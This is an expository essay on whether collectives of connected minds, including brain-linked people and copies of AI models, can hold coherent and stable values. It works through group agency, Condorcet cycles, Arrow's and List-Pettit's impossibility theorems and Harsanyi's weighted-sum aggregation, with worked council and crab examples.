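# Would a Collective of Connected Minds Have Stable, Coherent Values?

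## What would it mean for connected minds to have values of their own?

A hivemind, or collective mind, is a group of minds whose members influence one another so closely that it can make sense to treat the group as one mind. The best-known example is the Borg of *Star Trek*, who absorb whole species into a single will. Philosophers and engineers also apply the idea to companies, people whose brains exchange signals directly, and copies of an AI program that share memory. All of these are collectives, meaning sets of minds that one can treat as a single possible holder of values, whether or not the set has experiences of its own. Coupling is how strongly each member's views respond to the others' views. A holder's values are whatever it ranks as better or worse and, other things equal, tries to bring about.

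### Two ways of being one mind

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (Danaher and Petersen, 2020) distinguishes a broad sense of "hivemind" from a narrow one. In the broad sense, individual agents together form another agent with some moral significance. In the narrow sense, the members have merged into the collective so fully that they have no moral value of their own and cannot be recovered as separate beings. Danaher and Petersen think the difference is a matter of degree, and that most people already belong to several broad hiveminds, since couples, teams, companies and states all count to some extent. They aim to persuade readers only that the hivemind society is one potentially desirable future among others.

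They also distinguish two scales on which minds can merge. Rational unity is how far a group forms a single rational agent, with shared beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation. Phenomenological unity is how far the members share experience, so that in some sense they see, hear or feel the same thing. A group can be high on one scale and low on the other, and its place on each depends on how much the members share and for how long.

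A committee has some rational unity while it meets and not much afterwards. A company has more, and for longer, because it keeps budgets and plans and employs people to notice when two departments work against each other. Both have little or no phenomenological unity. Their members do not feel each other's headaches, and List (2018) tentatively argues in *What is it like to be a group agent?* that such groups have no group-level consciousness either.

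Brain-to-brain interfaces, which read signals from one brain and deliver them to another, have not yet climbed far up the experience scale, though they seem the obvious way to do it. In the *BrainNet* experiment (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018), two "senders" watched a Tetris-like game and decided whether a falling block should turn. Electrodes on the scalp picked up each decision. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex of a third person, the "receiver", then produced a flash of light for yes and no flash for no. The receiver could not see the part of the screen that mattered and had to act on the flashes. Five groups of three people got 81.25% of the trials right on average, or 13 out of 16. The software deliberately corrupted one sender's decisions in 10 of the 16 trials, and receivers learned to rely on the other sender. But each exchange carried only one bit. Xu wrote in October 2026,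 in *Mine or Yours?*, that such interfaces still pass only simple signals. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues suggest in *Merging Minds* (2023) that "connected minds" may be a better name than "collective minds" for now.

Brains have been connected more extensively in nature than in the laboratory. Sebo's *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds* cites the Hogan twins, conjoined sisters whose brains are joined by a bridge of tissue. They report that they can see through each other's eyes and think each other's thoughts, and they switch between joint and individual control of some limbs.

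Copies of one AI model run on the same weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds), so they start with the same dispositions. This puts them high on the rational scale before they communicate. Where they stand on the other scale depends on whether language models have experiences at all, and nobody knows. It is also unclear how many minds there are. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines an AI agent, a system that acts over many steps towards a goal, which starts seventeen instances of itself for one job. These could be counted as one agent or seventeen. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) points out that if an AI's weights or goal make it "itself", that self can exist in many places at once. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the view of the philosopher David Chalmers, who prefers to count threads, which are chains of running instances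 that each pass one conversation's context to the next. Counting threads is convenient for asking about collectives because each thread can pick up different information and instructions. Seventeen threads can therefore come to disagree, and whether they add up to one holder of values stays an open question instead of being true by definition.

### What a group needs before it can want anything

Whether a collective has values of its own depends mainly on its rational unity. A company can pursue a goal for decades even though no two employees share a sensation. Nor does shared sensation guarantee shared aims. Danaher and Petersen mention Chang and Eng Bunker, nineteenth-century conjoined twins who seem to have had very different personalities. Shared experience still matters for other questions, such as whether harm to a collective is one harm or many. It might also bring the members' desires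 closer together, but that would be a gain in rational unity and could be assessed as one.

Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) gives the standard account of how much rational unity a group needs before it makes sense to say that the group itself wants something. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) restates the requirements. An agent has states that represent how things are, which play the role of beliefs; states that set out how things should be, which play the role of desires or goals; and the capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals in light of those beliefs. A bakery chain meets all three conditions if it forecasts that flour prices will rise, plans to hold the price of bread, and therefore buys flour early.

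On List's account, firms, courts and states qualify as agents because social scientists cannot explain what these bodies do without attributing goals to them. The pedestrians on a street do not qualify and, more surprisingly, workers on strike do not either. Strikers act together, but each worker still decides individually, and we explain nothing more by positing a further agent. Members of a group agent need not agree with one another. A court can be bitterly split and still be an agent, as long as we cannot explain its overall behaviour without treating it as one.

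That is a fairly low bar. It requires a group to have goals and says little about whether the goals fit together.

### Preferences, judgments and the price of a cycle

Economists and philosophers have a few terms for describing how well someone's values fit together. For example, a town council might have an empty plot of land where it could put a park, a library or a car park.

- A preference ordering ranks the options from best to worst, ties allowed. Example: park first, library second, car park third.
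- Transitivity is the requirement that comparisons carry over: whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Example: a council that prefers the park to the library and the library to the car park must prefer the park to the car park.
- A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Example: park 10, library 6, car park 1.
- A judgment set is the collection of statements that someone accepts on some list of connected questions. Example: "we have £2 million", "a library costs £3 million" and "we cannot afford a library". This set is consistent, and it would stop being so if the council replaced the last statement with "we can afford a library".

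The numbers in a utility function become more than labels when outcomes are uncertain. Expected utility theory, in the form that Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends, says that a rational agent ranks risky prospects by

$$EU(X) = \sum_{o} u(o)\,p_X(o),$$

where $p_X(o)$ is the probability that prospect $X$ leads to outcome $o$, and $u(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. With the council's numbers, an even chance of a park or a car park is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$. The council should therefore take the library for certain, at 6.

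The simplest way for preferences to fail is a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function fits a cycle, because it would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$. In practice, no option is best, because the holder always likes one of the others better.

Gustafsson illustrates the cost with an example from 1955. A job candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers that to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it has more prestige for only slightly less money, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But the candidate prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in prestige. The dean notices this and charges the candidate $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post. He then charges $20 to swap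 the assistant post for the associate one, and another $20 to swap that for the full professorship. This series of trades, called a money pump, leaves the candidate with the original contract, $60 poorer, and willing to pay for the next round too.

Gustafsson does not find this simple version very convincing, because a candidate who knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards. The candidate can see that accepting the second trade will lead to accepting the third, and so to paying $60 for nothing, and that it is better to stop after the first trade. Gustafsson therefore constructs other money pumps that work even against agents with foresight. Baumann (2022) rejects the conclusion, arguing in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

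The worry is, if anything, more pressing for a collective than for a single person. Majority voting can produce a cycle even when no member's own preferences are cyclical, so the cycle may not be due to any member's mistake. The defence by foresight is also harder for a group to make, because the people who vote on the third trade may not be the people who planned the first. And even without a dean to collect the money, whoever sets the order of the options may be able to decide the outcome.

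### Coherent, stable, good

A collective can have consistent values that one could not rely on. Consistency and reliability are easy to confuse, but they involve three separate tests, and a collective can pass any of them while failing the others.

Coherence concerns a single moment. Values are coherent when they contain no contradiction: no cycle among the preferences and no inconsistent judgment set.

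Values are stable when they stay the same over time and survive small disturbances, such as one member's absence or a reordered agenda, unless new information gives a reason to change. A council that ranks the park first on Monday and the car park first on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, may be coherent on both days, but its values are unstable. The change would not count as instability if the council had learned on Monday night that the plot floods every spring. Incoherent values can also be very stable, as when a committee goes round the same cycle of preferences for years.

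The last test is whether the collective's values are good, or at least faithful to its members. Values can also meet one of these standards without meeting the other. Danaher and Petersen note that a white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery. A collective of such men could have had coherent, stable values that matched its members' views exactly, and those values would have been terrible. A collective might also hold better values than its members do and so no longer represent them. Which standard matters more depends on the collective's purpose. Faithfulness matters more for a parliament, which has to represent its voters, than for a panel of medical experts.

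### Combining views and changing them

A collective can come to have values through aggregation or transformation. Aggregation takes the members' views as they are and combines them into one view for the collective, using a procedure called an aggregation rule, such as voting. In transformation, the members' own views change through contact with one another. If five friends want different dinners, they can vote, and two of them may end up eating Thai food reluctantly. They can also talk until all five want Thai food, so that no vote is needed.

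Most real collectives both transform their members' views and aggregate them, usually by arguing first and voting afterwards. The receiver in BrainNet in effect acted as an aggregation rule, weighing two yes-or-no signals and learning to give one of them more weight. The distinction still matters because the tests above apply differently to each route. Aggregation leaves the members' views unchanged, so one can check how faithful the collective's values are to them. Coherence is harder, since a family of impossibility theorems shows that no rule can guarantee it while also meeting several modest-looking fairness conditions. If transformation brings everyone to the same coherent ranking, the collective is coherent too. But faithfulness then becomes hard even to define, because it is unclear whether the collective should be true to what its members wanted before they were connected or to what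 they want now.

Strong coupling makes that question more pressing. Lyreskog and colleagues worry that future brain interfaces might induce new desires in a recipient, with no clear answer as to whose desires they originally were. Nobody can test this on people yet, but Xu ran a similar experiment on language models. Two copies of one model, a receiver and its partner, each read a private card about choosing a delivery service. The cards set different priorities, such as fastest delivery and highest reliability, and only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge for Thursdays. Xu then let the receiver read the partner's key-value cache, the store of internal states that a model keeps for text it has already processed. The receiver could then state the surcharge every time. But when asked which priority it had been given at the start, it named its partner's in about half of its answers, as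 one would expect if it ignored whose priority was whose. It never did so without the link. In one run, with the partner's memory given double weight, a receiver that had picked a plan for its reliability later wrote that it had picked a different plan for its speed, because speed mattered most to it.

The form of the connection made a large difference. When the partner's thoughts arrived as a signed text message, the receiver never mistook the partner's priority for its own. When Xu placed the partner's cache in front of the receiver's own context instead of on top of it, the error rate fell from 49% to 5% in one model, Qwen3-4B, but only to 43% in the other, Llama-3.1-8B. Both are small models, and Xu measured their answers, which may differ from how they would act. Even so, the result casts doubt on checking a closely linked collective by asking its members whether it still reflects what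 they wanted. Some of them may sincerely report a value that came from another member, and only a record from before the link would show it. Populations of AI agents that exchange ordinary messages have a milder version of the same problem.

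## Can a fair rule turn the members' views into one coherent set?

Suppose the members of a collective keep their own views and want only a rule that combines them. With two options, majority voting works well. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, gives all members equal weight, treats both options alike, and ensures that a vote switched toward an option never hurts it and breaks any tie in its favor. Majority voting can fail when there is a third option, or when members vote on two questions whose answers are linked.

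### Majorities that go in a circle

Take the town council with the empty plot, and give it three members:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | park | library | car park |
| Ben | library | car park | park |
| Cleo | car park | park | library |

Ana and Cleo prefer the park to the library. Ana and Ben prefer the library to the car park. Ben and Cleo prefer the car park to the park. The council's majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although each member's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, and theorists now use "Condorcet winner" for an option that beats every other option head to head. The council has no such option. If the chair puts two options to the vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third will win, so the chair can choose the outcome by choosing the order of the votes.

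One might blame majority voting and look for a better rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the search is hopeless if the rule has to meet a short list of conditions. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, set the theorem out as follows. There are at least two members and at least three options. Each member ranks all the options, ties allowed, and the rule has to return a collective ranking of the same kind, without cycles. The conditions are:

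- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the members might hold.
- The Pareto condition: if every member prefers A to B, so does the collective.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective's ranking of A against B depends only on how the members rank A against B. Where Ben puts the car park cannot affect the council's choice between the park and the library.
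- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose preference always becomes the collective's, whatever the others prefer.

No rule meets all four conditions and always returns a ranking. Majority voting on each pair meets all four, but as the council found, it sometimes produces a cycle.

WordDisk's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* gives a short proof taken from Amartya Sen and Ariel Rubinstein. A group of members is decisive for one option over another if the collective adopts that preference whenever the whole group holds it, no matter what everyone else thinks. By the Pareto condition, the full membership is decisive for every pair of options. The proof works by showing that any decisive group contains a smaller decisive group.

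A group that can decide one pair of options can decide every pair. Suppose the collective prefers the park to the library whenever everyone in a certain group does, even if everyone outside the group disagrees. Now consider any case in which the whole group prefers the park to the car park. By independence, the library's position cannot affect that comparison, so we can place the library between the other two in the group's rankings and at the top of everyone else's. The collective then prefers the park to the library, because the group does, and the library to the car park, because everyone does. By transitivity, it prefers the park to the car park, whatever the outsiders think about that pair. Repeating the argument with other options shows the same for every other pair.

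Next, suppose a decisive group with two or more members is split into Reds and Blues. The Reds have Ana's ranking, the Blues have Ben's, and everybody outside the group has Cleo's. Reds and Blues both prefer the library to the car park, so the collective does too. If the collective ranks the park above the car park, it agrees with the Reds alone, so the Reds are decisive for that pair and, by the previous step, for every pair. If it does not, it ranks the library above the car park and the car park at least as high as the park. It therefore ranks the library above the park, which only the Blues prefer, so the Blues are decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Since the membership is finite, repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

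The split deliberately uses Condorcet's three rankings. According to *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026), D'Antoni, and later Livson and Prokopenko, proved that Arrow's theorem formally generalises Condorcet's paradox. Any rule that meets the Pareto condition, independence and non-dictatorship produces a cycle for some combination of rankings.

The proof does not depend on the members being human or hiding anything from one another. The rule already has every member's full ranking, so a faster or more intimate link between the members would help only if it changed the rankings or carried more than rankings.

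### How far a cycle can travel

A cycle is a nuisance with three options, but it could be much worse with infinitely many. Suppose the council has to decide how many millions of pounds to spend on parks and libraries. Ana's ideal is 10 for parks and 10 for libraries, Ben's is 20 and 10, and Cleo's is 15 and 19. Each member prefers whichever plan is closer to their ideal on a graph with parks on one axis and libraries on the other. The council starts with a sensible compromise and then takes three votes, each between the current plan and a new one.

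| Plan (parks, libraries) | Distance from Ana's ideal | From Ben's | From Cleo's | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 13 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | starting point |
| 15, 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | Ana and Ben |
| 8, 14 | 4.5 | 12.6 | 8.6 | Ana and Cleo |
| 22, 22 | 17.0 | 12.2 | 7.6 | Ben and Cleo |

Every vote passes by two to one, and the council ends up with a plan that all three members like less than the one they started with. They would then vote unanimously to return to the original plan, and the same series of votes could happen again.

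Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that this kind of drift is normal when majority rule operates over two or more dimensions. Unless the members' ideals happen to balance, some chain of majority votes leads from any plan to any other. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, cite Charles Plott's 1967 condition for this balance, which requires the ideals to be radially symmetric. Roughly, each member who wants to move the plan one way must be matched by another who wants to move it the opposite way. They consider such symmetry highly unlikely in a large national election. Without it, whoever controls the order of the votes has, at least in theory, great power over the result.

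McKelvey's theorem shows that a sequence of majority votes from one plan to another exists, but not that a group will follow it. For that to happen, Ana, Ben and Cleo would have to vote on each plan as it comes, without considering what will be proposed next, and someone would have to find the right proposals. An agenda-setter who knows the members' ideals exactly could find them more easily, and closely linked minds may know one another's ideals very well.

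### How often do cycles happen?

Analyses usually start by assuming that every ranking is equally likely and that members choose independently. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) tabulates the chance of a Condorcet winner on that assumption. With three members and three options, the chance is 94.4%, since only 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings give a cycle. As the number of members grows without limit, it falls to 91.2%. Increasing the number of options has a larger effect, and with ten options and a very large number of members, the chance is only 51.1%.

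Those are figures for people with nothing in common. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, also consider the Mallows model, in which members lean towards some reference ranking $r_0$. A member holds the ranking $r$ with probability

$$p_r = \gamma e^{-\rho\, d(r, r_0)},$$

where $d(r, r_0)$ counts the swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn $r$ into $r_0$, $\rho$ measures how strong the common leaning is, and $\gamma$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If $\rho = 0$, all rankings are equally likely again. If $\rho$ is even slightly above zero, the chance that the top option of the reference ranking is a Condorcet winner tends to 100% as the electorate grows. So a weak shared outlook is enough, given sufficient numbers. The result assumes that members form their rankings independently, though, which connected minds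 do not.

Real elections look more like the optimistic model. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. People had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers turned these ratings into rankings. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also checked all of the roughly 8,100 sets of three parties or candidates and found cycles in five.

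Actual ranked ballots give similar results. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found no Condorcet winner in 2 of 538 American elections, 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and none of 328 Australian ones. One American case was a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California. In head-to-head comparisons, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson got the seat despite the loss to Manigo. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes the race as the first documented election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank every candidate.

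Many collectives are small and deal with odder questions than national elections do, so evidence from other kinds of votes is also relevant. In 22,309 polls from a free internet voting service, Todd and Volić found no Condorcet winner about 26% of the time, though some of those cases may be ties. The polls that did have a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers many kinds of ranking data, including data from the Tour de France. Overall, 86% of its "elections" have a strict Condorcet winner, but only 37% of its city rankings do. Harrison-Trainor also lists studies that report cycles in legislatures, including one over amendments to an American farm spending bill in 1953.

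Barbaro and Kurella think ideology explains most of the order in voters' preferences. People like a party less the further it stands from them on a left-right scale, so few of them rank the party in the middle last. In the Netherlands in 2017, for example, fewer than 20% put the centre-left D66 below both the conservative VVD and the Greens. But in 83% of the elections the ratings had two or three underlying dimensions, and McKelvey's theorem would lead us to expect disorder there. One likely reason the voters were orderly anyway is that the surveys covered at most nine parties or candidates, so a path like the council's had few options to pass through.

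A collective will therefore rarely produce a cycle when its members roughly share an outlook and rank a short list of options. A collective that has to settle the details of many policies at once is much less protected from cycles, and I expect questions about values to be more often of this kind.

### When the questions are linked

Values include judgments as well as rankings, and some judgments follow from others. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have to decide whether to allow a painful medical experiment on a crab. All three agree that the experiment is wrong if and only if the crab can suffer and causing suffering here is wrong.

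| Member | This being can suffer | Causing suffering here is wrong | The experiment is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Ben thinks the medical benefits would justify the pain. Cleo thinks the crab would feel no pain. Each member's views are consistent, including Ana's. But if the three vote on each statement, they conclude that the crab can suffer, that causing suffering here is wrong, and that the experiment is fine.

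The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts, where judges can agree by majority that there was a valid contract and that the defendant's conduct breached it, and still find by majority that the defendant is not liable. Pettit gave the general version the name "discursive dilemma". List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, then proved that replacing majority voting with some other rule does not solve it. Their theorem covers any set of questions that includes two independent statements, the statement that both are true, and the denials of these. Each member's judgments are complete (for every statement, the member accepts it or its denial), consistent, and closed under logic, so that a member who accepts some statements also accepts what follows from them. No rule can guarantee a collective set with the same three properties if it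 also meets these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of such judgment sets.
- Anonymity: all members count equally, so swapping two members' judgments changes nothing.
- Systematicity: the collective's judgment on a statement depends only on the members' judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The crab example shows why. Exactly two members accept each of three statements: "this being can suffer", "causing suffering here is wrong", and "the experiment is not wrong". Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two accept each statement, so systematicity requires the same verdict on all three. If the collective accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that the crab cannot suffer, that causing suffering here is not wrong, and that the experiment is wrong, which is also a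 contradiction. For larger odd-numbered groups, List and Pettit add pairs of members with opposite judgments, which keeps support for the three statements equal. For even-numbered groups, they use a tie.

The theorem resembles Arrow's, but neither follows directly from the other.

| | Arrow | List and Pettit |
|---|---|---|
| What members contribute | rankings of three or more options | yes-or-no judgments on linked statements |
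| Equality among members | no dictator | equal weight for everyone |
| Unanimous agreement | must carry over to the collective | no condition |
| What a verdict may depend on | only the members' rankings of that pair | only their judgments on that statement, by one standard for all statements |

List and Pettit compare the two results and show how to rewrite a ranking as a set of judgments, such as "the park is better than the library", linked by transitivity. Condorcet's cycle then becomes a case of the discursive dilemma. They see no obvious way to translate judgments into rankings, because a person's judgments show which full set of answers that person likes best but not how they rank the rest.

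Systematicity is the easiest condition to attack, because it is unclear why a collective should treat a premise and a conclusion alike. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, calls the condition questionable and prefers plain independence, which doesn't require one standard across all statements. But the weaker condition causes much the same trouble. Mongin reviews later theorems showing that, for suitably linked questions, the only rules left are degenerate ones such as dictatorship or oligarchy, the rule of a fixed inner group.

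### The ways out, and what they cost

A collective can avoid the conclusions of these theorems by giving up any one of their conditions, and it can keep the rest. The least painful way is to have members whose views do not clash in the wrong way. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles if an odd number of members have single-peaked preferences, meaning that all the options fit on one line and each member likes an option less the further it lies from his or her favourite in either direction. The favourite of the median member, whose favourite is in the middle, then beats every other option. Against any option to its right, it gets the votes of the median member and everyone to the left, and against any option to its left, it gets the votes of the median member and everyone to the right. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that Condorcet's three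 rankings cannot be single-peaked on any line. Nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one of three options last, but the park, the library and the car park each come last for somebody.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) gives a condition for judgments that involves ordering the members instead of the options. The members' judgments have unidimensional alignment if the members can be ordered from left to right so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all to the left or all to the right of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the median member is then in the majority on every statement, so the collective adopts that member's consistent judgments. No such order exists in the crab case. But if Cleo also denied that causing suffering here is wrong, the order Ana, Ben, Cleo would work, and the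 majority would agree with Ben on every statement.

Black's condition depends on the members' views lining up, and no voting rule can make them do so. Whether discussion can is an empirical question, and pressure to conform might have the same effect. The condition also requires the views to fit along a single line, so it guarantees nothing for a council that disagrees about parks and libraries at once.

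Another way to avoid the problem is to take account of how strongly members feel. The Borda count does this crudely by giving points for rank. With three options, a first place gets two points, a second gets one and a third gets none. Barbaro and Kurella give an example in which 60% of voters rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but per hundred voters B gets 140 points and A only 120, so B wins the Borda count. That may be the right result if the minority really cares more about the choice between A and B. But the count gives the minority's preference more weight only because they rank C between B and A. If C is withdrawn, A wins 60 to 40, so anyone who can add or remove an option with no chance of winning may be able to change the result. Adding up members' utilities, which measure the actual strength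 of their preferences, would avoid relying on C's position but requires a common scale for different minds.

Collectives that deal with linked judgments often decide the premises first. Ana, Ben and Cleo would vote on whether the crab can suffer and whether causing suffering here is wrong, accept both by majority, and conclude that the experiment is wrong without voting on it. The result is always consistent if the premises are logically independent, but it can be a conclusion that nobody believes. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each premise has a two-to-one majority, so a group that decides by premises will make the sacrifice against its members'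 unanimous judgment.

A collective can also take questions in whatever order they arise and let earlier answers bind later ones. Most long-lived groups do something like this. List and Pettit describe a party that promises tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, and in September has to ask whether it will cut other spending. If it wants to keep both promises, its earlier votes may already have settled the matter. The weakness of the method is path dependence: the result depends on the order. Here is what happens when the three members vote on two of the crab questions and let logic answer the last:

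| Order of the votes | Can suffer? | Suffering wrong here? | Experiment wrong? | Whose judgments these are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering, then wrongness | yes | yes | yes (by logic) | Ana's |
| Experiment, then suffering | yes | no (by logic) | no | Ben's |
| Experiment, then wrongness | no (by logic) | yes | no | Cleo's |

All three results are coherent, but each overrules a two-to-one majority on one statement. Each also matches one member's judgments exactly, so whoever sets the agenda in effect chooses which member's judgments the collective adopts. Values that depend on the agenda are not stable. The order of votes can even determine what the collective believes about a question of fact. In the last row, it comes to believe that crabs feel nothing because it voted on the experiment first.

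A collective can keep its views consistent if it is willing to leave some questions unanswered. List and Pettit report a result of List's that when members vote on $k$ statements (counting a statement and its denial as one), accepting only those with support from more than $(k-1)/k$ of the members always gives a consistent set. Fewer than one in $k$ members reject any accepted statement, and there are at most $k$ such statements, so the rejecters cannot add up to the whole group even if no one rejects two of them. At least one member therefore accepts everything the collective accepts, and that member's views are consistent. The crab case has four statements, counting the agreed link between the other three, so a statement needs support from more than three quarters of the members. Only the link passes. The collective would accept how the three questions are related but answer none of them,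 and somebody would still have to decide whether the experiment goes ahead. List and Pettit warn that in most situations such a group would be in "a state of suspended animation".

The remaining option is to let one member decide. If that member's judgments are consistent, the collective's will be too, but the collective will also adopt that member's errors. In a milder version, a chief executive might step in only when the results of the votes conflict, and the members might have a right of appeal, much as shareholders can revolt against a board. But the weaker the authority, the more often the inconsistency will return.

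### Can a group agent answer to its members?

List and Pettit conclude that a collective can still have coherent values. The theorem rules out a collective that is rational and also follows its members' views on every statement separately. A collective can still follow those views more loosely, for instance by letting members decide the premises, and keep its overall set of judgments coherent. They call this "collectivising reason". The workers who sacrifice their pay have a group judgment that no individual worker shares, but it still results from what the workers think. A group like that can meet the requirements for agency in *Group Agency*.

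The reply successfully defends the possibility of group agents, but it is less convincing as a defence of the claim that a group agent's values belong to its members. The reply requires some statements to take priority over others, and List and Pettit admit that there is "no independent mark of priority" for identifying them. People may disagree about which statements are premises and which are conclusions. Somebody who is sure that experiments on crabs are acceptable could reasonably start from that and revise the rest to fit.

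Mongin makes a related criticism of the step from courts to groups in general, arguing that recasting the court's problem as a general discursive dilemma set aside significant conceptual concerns. In Kornhauser and Sager's court, legal doctrine fixes which issues the judges must resolve and how these determine the verdict. Other collectives usually have no doctrine that fixes what they decide first. Ana, Ben and Cleo have none, and the order they choose determines which member's judgments the group adopts.

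They could try to agree on an order before they know which questions will come up. That would stop anyone from choosing the order to suit a particular result. But if they disagree about the order, they will need a rule for combining their views on it, and a vote among three possible orders can end in a cycle.

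## Could the collective weigh its members' interests in one fixed way over time?

If the council knows how strongly Ana, Ben and Cleo feel about each option, as well as how they rank them, it can give each member's interests a weight, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Totals are ordinary numbers, so ranking the options by them cannot produce a cycle. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gives the classic argument that a rational collective has to work this way.

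### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The theorem starts from members who rank risky prospects by expected utility and a collective that does the same. Everyone agrees on the probabilities. The only tie between the collective and its members is a version of the Pareto condition: if every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the collective. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, explain that the collective's utility must then be a linear combination of the members' utilities. Apart from a constant that never affects a choice, the collective values a prospect $X$ at

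$$W(X) = \sum_i w_i\,EU_i(X),$$

where $EU_i(X)$ is member $i$'s expected utility and $w_i$ is a fixed weight. Slightly stronger Pareto conditions make every weight positive.

Because of the indifference condition, the collective's value for a prospect can depend only on each member's expected utility. If a fair coin decides between two prospects, each member values the toss halfway between them, and so does the collective, since it uses expected utility too. The same holds for a biased coin, except that the two values are weighted by their probabilities. The collective's value must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant.

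Here are some utilities that fit the three rankings that produced the council's cycle:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| Library | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Car park | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The park wins, the library comes second, and there is no cycle. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns rules that take only rankings as input.

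The weights are harder to justify than the sum. A utility function represents one person's preferences, and doubling all of Ben's numbers would represent his preferences just as well, but the library would then win by 26 to 19. The theorem doesn't determine how a unit of Ben's utility compares with a unit of Ana's, so somebody has to decide. One convention, which *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) mentions, rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. This gives a member who barely cares about the plot of land the same weight as one whose livelihood depends on it.

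Amartya Sen and John Weymark also questioned what the sum measures. They objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and that nothing connects these numbers to how well people's lives go. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" never had a precise quantitative meaning of its own that the numbers could fail to capture. The objection matters a great deal if the sum is supposed to be a theory of the good, but less if the collective only wants coherent preferences. Even then, the collective needs weights that its members can accept.

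Anyone who rejects the sum has to give up one of the assumptions. Suppose a coin toss will give either Ana or Ben 10 units of utility and the other nothing, and the alternative is 4 units each for certain. A collective that cares only about whoever ends up worst off prefers the certain 4, even though Ana and Ben both prefer the coin toss because each expects 5 from it.

### Two men who both want a duel

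Harsanyi's assumption that everyone agrees on the probabilities does a lot of work. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate this with two gentlemen who are about to fight a duel. In a version with slightly different numbers, each man values winning at 1, losing at −4 and not fighting at 0, and each is 90% sure that he will win. For each of them, the duel is worth

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-4) = 0.5,$$

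so both want to fight. Now suppose that they agreed on some probability $p$ that the first man wins. The duel would be worth $p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$ to him and $(1-p) - 4p = 1 - 5p$ to his opponent. These add up to −3 for every value of $p$, as they must, because one man always gains 1 and the other always loses 4. A collective that weighs the two men equally and has any single view of their chances will therefore oppose a duel that both of them want.

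In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (a 1993 discussion paper, published as a journal article in 1995), Mongin proved that the conflict is general. Suppose each member maximises expected utility using their own probabilities, and the members' beliefs and values differ enough. Under a strong Pareto condition, which requires the collective to follow one member's preference whenever no other member objects, the collective cannot also maximise expected utility. Under weaker Pareto conditions it can, but only by adopting one member's probabilities or one member's utilities.

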